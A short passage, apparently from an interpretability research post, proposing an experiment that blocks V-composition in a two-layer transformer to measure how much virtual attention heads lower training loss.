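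A direct test would be to train a two-layer model on ordinary text with layer-2 values computed only from the embedding, while layer-2 queries and keys still read the complete residual stream. This would prevent virtual heads from forming but still allow induction heads. Comparing the model's final loss with a normal model's would show how much having V-composition during training lowers the loss. Single heads might take over some of what virtual heads normally do. Elhage and colleagues suspect that ordinary heads don't attend two tokens back because virtual heads already do so, so heads that do this might appear in the restricted model.
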